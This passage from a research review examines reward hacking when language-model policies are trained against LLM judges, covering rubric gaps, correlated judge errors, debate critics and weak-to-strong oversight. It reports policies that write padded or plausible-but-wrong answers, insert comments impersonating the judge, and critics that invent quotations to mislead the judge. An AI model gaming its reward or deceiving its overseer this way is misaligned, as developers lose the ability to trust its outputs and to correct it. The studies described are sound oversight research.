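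The developers of each new benchmark tend to report that theirs predicts best, usually with policies and reward models they chose themselves, so an independent comparison would be more informative than another high correlation. A correlation with the quality of the trained policy also doesn't show why a judge produced a good policy. The policy may have improved quickly and training may have stopped before it learned to exploit the judge, in which case the result gives no assurance about a longer run.

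## Which errors survive however strong the judge is?

A judge can apply its instructions perfectly and still reward poor answers if the instructions leave out something important. It can also share mistakes with the policy and with the other judges a developer might use to check it, in which case they all agree and the error goes unnoticed. It isn't clear that a more capable judge would avoid either problem.

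The best evidence on omissions comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by researchers at Scale AI. They separated a judge's mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself.

### Weak and strong judges with the same criteria

Each prompt had its own rubric of weighted criteria. The judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the share of the total weight that those criteria carried. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and gpt-oss-120b was the strong one.

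Three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a panel of reference judges. They scored the same answers with the same rubrics as the training judge, so any difference in scores came from how the judges applied the criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three reference judges rejected.

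| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Results on an outside test, HealthBench, support the panel. HealthBench consists of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers. When the policy was trained against the weak judge, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. When it was trained against the strong judge, its score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

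The false credits that remain under the strong judge may not all be exploitation, since their share did not grow. A judge's verdicts also vary a little by chance, and a criterion that flips from "not met" to "met" counts as newly credited. The panel may also be wrong in some cases. In a comparison with medical and science experts, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. But the experts marked answers by older GPT-4 models, so this comparison doesn't show whether the strong judge or the panel is right about a trained policy's answers.

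GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as gpt-oss-120b, but the two judges failed in similar ways. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), credited something the answer had only implied (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29%). These proportions hardly changed during training. The researchers conclude that these are general difficulties in checking rubrics rather than quirks of one model. GPT-5.4 described the failures and a smaller model sorted them, which may have made the two judges look more alike than they are.

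### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run throughout training. As a cheaper check, the researchers proposed the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge at all. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy, with and without the rubric:

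$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})}{\text{length of } y}\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and π is the policy's probability. The gap is normally negative because the policy sees the rubric when it generates the answers. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, both peaked partway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore have used the gap to stop at about the right time without a panel.

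The method works only if the policy can already follow the rubric when given it. On medical prompts, the panel scored the untrained policy 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, so its answers with the rubric were a good target. The gap also measures progress only towards meeting the rubric's criteria. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the policies had become worse in ways the rubrics barely covered.

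### What the rubrics left out

The panel compared the original medical policy with the one trained under the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both policies from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
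| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These errors may survive because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. Criteria of that kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer answers made more claims, and so more false ones, but the proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting more inclusion criteria.

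A stronger judge can't deduct points for a fault that the reward doesn't count, but it did reduce the harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 0.95 under the strong judge and 2.26 under the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. Some of the harm under the weak judge therefore came from its mistakes in applying the rubrics.

The reversal in preferences is less striking because, in the comparison without a rubric, the judges were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The rubrics mostly ignored these qualities, so the reversal shows that the two sets of instructions reward different things. The ratings that favour the original policy also come from models again, not human readers. The researchers describe the link to the rubrics' weights as a correlation. Training again with more criteria that penalize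 errors would test whether the link is causal.

Some proposed remedies can't supply a missing criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy trains on a changing list. This may make a judge's habits harder to exploit, but the judge still won't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a rubric judge so that the onset of exploitation is easy to identify in a controlled setting. Liu and colleagues' policies exploited a judge that had detailed criteria, so such criteria don't prevent exploitation by themselves.

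### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Even with a complete rubric, a judge won't catch a false claim that it classifies as true. If other capable models make the same errors, replacing the judge with a better one or adding a second may not help much.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models often agree just by both being right. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

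$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}$$

The observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. In the chance term, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give the correct option, and m is the number of options. The formula assumes that unrelated models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree only as often as expected by chance, and the maximum is 1.

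For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. For two models that each answer 90% correctly, the same 80% agreement is slightly below chance, and κ is −0.07.

Goel and colleagues applied this similarity measure to 130 models on two large sets of questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

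Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend using a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random errors, and 42% among 349 models on another, compared with 13% for random errors. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for shared developers and architectures. Goel and colleagues also used the larger leaderboard, so only the smaller one and a set of job application ratings offer independent support.

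Both baselines assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. If one is much more tempting than the rest, models with little in common will still choose it together. Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong. A later study, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), uses the errors of other models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are, then removes that effect from the agreement of the pair it is testing. This better tests whether two particular models share something that other models don't. The correction matters less to a developer choosing a judge, because a mistake that nearly every model makes would count as expected agreement, and the judge would still miss it.

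Judges also favour answers from models that resemble them, not just their own answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. With accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. It was weaker for the larger Qwen and Llama judges, at 0.42 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model compared with 0.60 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Similarity may therefore affect a stronger judge's marks less, even though strong models as a group make increasingly similar mistakes.

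### A policy can inherit its judge's doubts

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses 814 training runs to study how a judge's errors pass to the policy. Policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer the judge accepted earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At its usual threshold, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies trained against it never learned to say "I don't know". Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

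Before training, Llama-3.1-8B could name the capitals of 187 former states, such as Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary, that did not appear in its training questions. Afterwards it continued to name the capitals of present-day states, but answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former ones. When the researchers blocked that phrase, it could still give the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer for.

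Twelve training answers were enough to cause this. On its 750 training questions, the policy correctly named a former state's capital 12 times, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers. When they accepted all 12, Llama refused to name 31% of the former-state capitals it could name before. This rose to 85% when they rejected four and 97% when they rejected all 12.

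Verdicts on individual answers had much less effect on new questions. Judges accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against them more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 on new ones. A judge's knowledge also had little effect on new questions. Training with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on these questions than training with no outside knowledge.

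In most of the earlier experiments, policies learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Here the judge rejected right answers and the policy stopped giving them, which can be just as harmful. On PopQA, the question set that included the capitals, Llama's true score fell from 80.7 to 69.0.

A better judge may not cause this blind spot. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge refused none of the questions about capitals and had higher true scores. But Sonnet used its usual threshold, and the small Qwen judge caused no such refusals at its usual threshold either, so the comparison doesn't separate the judge's strength from its strictness. The experiments also covered only short factual questions, and a KL penalty kept the policies near their starting point. When Yue and Vance tried a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories,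 so it is unclear whether policies learn such blind spots from judges in open-ended work.

### Why a panel may keep a shared blind spot

A panel removes the errors of individual judges, but not the errors that most of them share. Yue and Vance tested four judges from different developers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 crucial answers, and the two policies trained on that vote refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals.

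Zhou found a similar problem with wrong answers that judges accept. In the maths experiment where acceptance had risen without any gain in accuracy, Qwen3-4B wrote the solutions and judged them, and other models then judged them too. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much more often each judge accepted right answers than wrong ones after training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Right minus wrong, after training |
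|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% | 9 |

The policy had learned to fool more than one judge and had become, in Zhou's phrase, more convincing, not more correct. After training, all three judge families accepted a wrong answer in 255 cases where they had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer. In 117 of those cases, none of them had accepted the earlier answer. The wrong answers they accepted became shorter on average and looked tidy, but their arithmetic was wrong.

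The Llama judge accepted the fewest wrong answers, but it also rejected about a third of the right ones. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones after training, even though it came from the same model family as the policy. Using a judge from a different family therefore did not make up for lower capability, and neither judge was good enough.

Zhou argues that, in theory, panels fail if all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. A plausible enough answer will then persuade every judge and pass any vote in which an extra approval never counts against an answer. The judges' errors overlapped less than this argument might suggest. All three judges accepted 581 of the same wrong answers, compared with about 497 if their verdicts had been independent. Most of the panel's failure thus came from each judge accepting so many wrong answers,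 and better judges would probably have helped.

Shared errors mattered more in programming. On code from an untrained policy, three judges from two families unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The panel still accepted fewer wrong programs than its best member, which accepted 26%.

When Zhou used the maths panel as the reward, the policy learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted. The panel accepted 73% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training, and a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel accepted 85%, up from 56%. A panel that catches some errors in a fixed set of answers may therefore catch far fewer once a policy trains against it.

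### Judges that commit to their own answer first

Changing the judge's procedure helped far more than adding judges. When Zhou told Qwen3-4B to recompute the solution before scoring it, Qwen3-4B still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two and could accept only a match. Qwen3-4B could see the proposed answer in both cases. A Llama judge accepted 3.5% under the match-only rule.

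The rule works because a judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake:

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

The judge's accuracy here means its accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong. The limit was about 7% in this experiment, so the proposed answer must have influenced the calculation of the judge that accepted 72% after being told to recompute.

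Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both the policy and the judge. Exploitation appeared in three of five runs. In the two that Zhou rechecked, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it scored them directly, but no more than 1% when it first solved the problems without seeing the answers.

These results come from a favourable case, in which the judge was much better at maths than the policy it was judging. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as the judge but only about 20% as the policy, because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning to create room for errors.

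Committing first helped less when the judge was weaker at the task. In programming, Zhou selected the judge's favourite of 16 programs and measured how far the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate. Committing first reduced this excess from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

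The method also needs an answer that the judge can match responses against. In the Arena-Hard-V2 tests, Liu and colleagues' policies still fooled GPT-4.1 even though it wrote its own answer first. It could still prefer an answer that differed from its own, as any judge of open-ended work must be able to do.

### Exploitation, or a ceiling on learning?

A mistake that the judge and the policy share need not lead to exploitation. Suppose the judge accepts Sydney as the capital of Australia and the policy always gives that answer. Training then leaves the error in place, and the judge's mistake limits what the policy can learn. Kim and colleagues observed this limit when they used models as judges on multiple-choice questions. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted errors they shared, and underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers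 to questions they got wrong.

However, if the policy sometimes answers Canberra, the same judge penalizes the right answer and rewards the wrong one, so training makes the policy worse. Whether a shared false belief only limits improvement or does harm therefore depends on how often the policy would otherwise have been right.

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues measured agreement on fixed questions, which can't show whether a policy will move towards the shared errors. Goel and colleagues do provide evidence of the ceiling. When they trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models gained more where the two had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. Zhou's experiments do show exploitation, because the policy's errors changed during training and the judge accepted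 them more often. But the judge isn't the only reason the policy's accuracy stayed flat, since accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points even with the true answers as the reward.

Yue and Vance removed the outside judge. They sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained policy and, if at least 20 agreed, rewarded that answer during training. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, the resulting policies scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key on a 100-point scale, and they refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. This method avoids adding another model's uncertainty, but it preserves errors that the policy makes confidently. In the one combination of policy and question set where the policy was badly overconfident, the method scored 3.4 points below training with the answer key.

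### When a judge from another family helps

Using a judge from a different model family helps with errors that are specific to one family. On Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard, models from the same developer agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. But most of the 42% average agreement is not due to a shared developer or architecture.

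Training experiments also show that using a different model as the judge reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge, acceptance ended 0.40 above accuracy, compared with about 0.61 when the policy's own model was the judge. Some of this improvement is probably because the Llama judge is stricter, which also reduces the policy's reward for right answers.

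A judge from a second model family is more useful if it can also detect errors that the training judge misses. The rubric panel detected errors that GPT-4o-mini missed, but its members were much more capable than GPT-4o-mini and mostly came from other developers. In Zhou's maths experiment, replacing the policy's own model with Llama as judge cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 91% to 57%. Keeping the original model but making it commit to its own answer first cut the share to about 1%. Where answers can be matched or tested, an independent checking method is therefore likely to help more than another model that checks in the same way.

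## What follows when the judge must be weaker than the model it trains?

Zhou's judges could check answers independently because they were much better at the problems than the policy was. The developer of the most capable model has no better model to use as a judge, so the reward has to come from people, an earlier model, or a copy of the model itself.

Developers of smaller models can train them against a larger judge. NVIDIA, for example, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in *Nemotron-Cascade* against a reward model ten times its size. For work that no program can check, such as creative writing, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe current training as relying largely on expert labels, ratings by language models, or both, citing the 2025 reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward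 Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to supply the reward for the next generation. Their forecast is about the field and does not describe how Google trains its models today.

Each source of reward has weaknesses. People can't read everything, since one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, and they can be fooled. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback encouraged convincing but wrong answers, as cited by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), whose paper shares the post's title and contains its experiments. A copy of the policy tends to share the policy's mistakes, and Zhou's policies exploited such a judge. An earlier model is fast and cheap but probably less capable, and if it stays fixed, it falls further behind as the policy improves.

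A judge that solves fewer problems than the policy may still be good at recognizing correct solutions. The stronger models in Elasky and colleagues' study solved 60% to 74% of problems, but correctly judged whether a given answer was right 76% to 91% of the time. These figures exaggerate the difference, because guessing yes or no can be right about half the time.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

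In 2023, researchers at OpenAI asked whether a weak supervisor has to limit a strong student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for people and a large one for a future model that people can't reliably evaluate. They fine-tuned the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the large model's potential the weak labels brought out:

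$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on true labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5, because training on weak labels closed half of the 20-point gap. A strong model that only imitated the weak one would have a PGR of 0.

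The models were from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. The largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap on 22 language tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

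The results were much worse for reward modelling, the task closest to judging. The students learned from a weaker model's guesses about which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training the students first to predict the text of the answers, without any preferences, added 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the best point brought the total to 30–40%, but finding that point required the true labels.

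When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because the student was starting to imitate the supervisor's errors. The curve resembles overoptimization, but the student was only learning labels the supervisor had already assigned.

Later work explains part of the benefit and shows how fragile it is. For regression, where a model predicts a number, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that

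$$\text{student's true error} \le \text{supervisor's true error} - \text{misfit}$$

where the misfit is the student's remaining error on the weak labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's true error is at most 0.20. The student gains by failing to learn some of what the supervisor gets wrong. Random disagreement wouldn't help, so the student must already represent the task well.

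EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, followed up on the OpenAI experiments and found that only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistently improving results. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the design to reward models and tests them on preferences that differ from those in training, where earlier gains may not carry over.

None of these experiments trains a policy against a live judge. When the labels are fixed, a supervisor that misjudges an unusual kind of answer, one that appears once in 10,000, gets one label in 10,000 wrong, which barely affects the student. Training against a live judge can make that kind of answer more common, as it did with the lone opening brace.

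Student size may also matter differently in the two settings. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, perhaps because a weaker model's errors are irregular and hard to learn. But a policy trained against a weak judge can exploit it by learning just one error, if it can trigger that error on every prompt.

Success with fixed labels therefore doesn't establish that training against a live judge is safe. Burns and colleagues did not study the reinforcement learning step, and they listed optimization against a reward model built this way as an open problem. A high PGR would still help, because the developer could turn the newest model into a better judge than the supervisor that labelled its data, although a policy trained against that judge could also learn to exploit its errors.

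### A policy that overtakes its judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The task was competition mathematics similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in one comparison run.

The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker for most of training, but not at the beginning. The judge read each solution eight times, each time deciding whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts.

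To measure how reliable the judge remained, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{wz - xy}{\sqrt{(w+x)(y+z)(w+y)(x+z)}}$$

Here the judge accepts w correct answers and x wrong ones, and rejects y correct answers and z wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The measure falls if the judge becomes either too generous or too harsh.

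With this judge alone, the policy's accuracy rose to 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell steadily. At its peak, the policy solved about 6 percentage points more problems than the weaker judge that trained it could.

The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge's parameters were frozen, the change must have come from what the policy wrote. Training a policy against a judge may therefore reduce the careful reasoning for which a developer chose that judge.

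The exploits also carried over easily to new problems. With the judge's reward, scores on training and held-out problems stayed close. With true answers as the reward, the training score rose well above the held-out score, and the gap was even larger when the researchers used only a fifth of the data. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools a judge works on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, even a small number of exploitable prompts could teach a policy a habit it uses everywhere.

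### Adding a critic

As a remedy, Kenton and colleagues tested debate, which Irving and others had proposed as a training method in 2018. The policy writes a solution, then acts as a critic and writes a critique of it. The judge reads both. If the solution receives a reward of r, the critique receives 1 − r, so the critic benefits when the judge rejects the solution. Training updates the policy in both roles, but afterward the developer keeps only the solution-writing role and discards the critiques.

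The method helps the judge by using the policy's growing ability. The judge doesn't have to find a mistake in a long solution if the critic can point to it.

With the critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy no longer impersonated anyone. Its accuracy peaked slightly higher and then held roughly steady instead of collapsing:

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
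|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two rewards:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

This calculation is based on PGR but uses a different baseline. Burns and colleagues start from the supervisor's own performance, which here would be the 66.7% of problems the judge could solve. From that baseline, the judge alone recovered about 56% of the gap at its peak, and debate about 76%. The 45% is therefore not comparable with the 10% Burns and colleagues found for reward models.

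The extra 2 points are less important than the stability, since a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the top of the gap comes from a single run with true answers, and the researchers located each run's peak from its true accuracy. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent.

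The stability may also have a second cause. Debate used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. Both changes reduce the optimization pressure on the judge in a given number of steps. A run without a critic at the same lower rate would show how much of the delay comes from slower training.

The policy seems to have stopped improving rather than continued slowly towards the same collapse, so slowness may not be the whole explanation. Kenton and colleagues matched solutions from one stage of training with critiques from slightly earlier and later stages. Later versions of the policy wrote more successful solutions until about 40% of the way through training, and more successful critiques until about 25%. After those points, neither role improved consistently, and accuracy had levelled off too.

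### Weakening the judge further

The researchers then turned off the same judge's hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it faster. This result supports using stronger judges, but it can't show why they help, because the changes lowered both the judge's accuracy and its capability relative to the policy. Wang's experiments, which separated the two, gave little support to the view that the capability gap itself matters.

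A critic helped the handicapped judge, and a third turn, in which the policy answered the critique, helped more. The third turn had not helped the normal judge in preliminary tests. With all three turns, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. The handicapped judge's MCC was lower throughout but fell at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how accurate it is at the start.

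The debates themselves are less reassuring than the accuracy figures. With the handicapped judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solution had misread the problem. In the third turn, the policy replied with capital letters and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to mathematical detail than when it saw only one critique.

Other changes to the procedure did not help. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge had to pick the better of two solutions, apparently because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline. Using critics that did not learn alongside the policy worked no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse.

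Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train with the policy, but the evidence on this conflicts. Gould and colleagues report that they used best-of-n selection instead of training, and that critiques improved accuracy but optimizing the critic added little.

### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic is also trained against the judge, so it too can learn to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess.

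The 150-word limit is too short to explain some errors, and it blocks only one known weakness. Critics still objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers. In some runs, their instructions were to confirm correct solutions. They often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because they were rewarded for objecting.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which critics misled the judge. The policy was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The critics learned to attack every solution harshly, whatever its merits. In a four-turn version, the critic agreed that the solution looked correct, then condemned it in its last message, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected correct solutions increasingly often.

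The policy's solutions still improved. Its updates depended on how each attempt scored relative to other attempts at the same problem, so a judge that had become too harsh overall could still give the better attempts higher scores. This works only as long as the judge scores good solutions above bad ones.

When Wells and colleagues used the policy's own starting model as the judge, wrongful rejections rose more slowly and stayed less common. Here too, a stronger judge delayed exploitation without preventing it, though the published curves come from one random seed.

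The two studies differ in ways that might explain their results. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their policy could already solve before training, and they kept its reasoning short. Kenton and colleagues think the easy problems made this handicap necessary, whereas their own policy still had a lot to learn in both roles. Kenton and colleagues' strict word limits probably mattered too, since their critics dominated without the limits.

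### When a critic has something to add

Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at what a judge gains from a critic, without training any models. Five pairs of models worked on programming problems or on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed and defended an answer, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model gave the verdict. Unlike the critics of Kenton and colleagues, these critics could take either side.

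The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, compared with a one-sided defence of the answer. The measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The last column shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, first without the critic and then with it.

| Stronger model | Judge | Problems solved alone | Gain in macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking |
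|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critique instead of testing it. The judge's ability to solve the problems didn't explain the difference, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles and still benefited from the critic.

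*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a success and a failure. In the first, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The judge checked the supplied examples and accepted a faulty solution. The critic then pointed out the smallest possible total and gave a case below it. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict. In the second, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge rejected the objection, citing a special rule for zero that the program did not contain.

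In the three successful pairs, the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject many more correct ones. The first critique provided nearly all the benefit, and later replies made no measurable difference.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions for success always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The gain for the first Qwen pair also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

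An extra experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that how readily the judge checks can limit how much a critic helps. They used the true answers to train a critic to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the frozen judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. A critic may therefore be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and still have difficulty improving the judge's verdicts.

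All of these tasks had checkable answers. In an essay or a research plan, a critic can always find something to object to, and the judge may have no specific fact to check. It is still unknown whether a critic would protect the judge on such tasks or give the policy a second way to exploit it.

### Chains of overseers

Even if a weak judge can supervise a slightly stronger model, the skill gap may eventually become too large. One proposal is to move in small steps, with each supervised model supervising the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of such chains.

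They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to evade it. Each player has an Elo rating for its role. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

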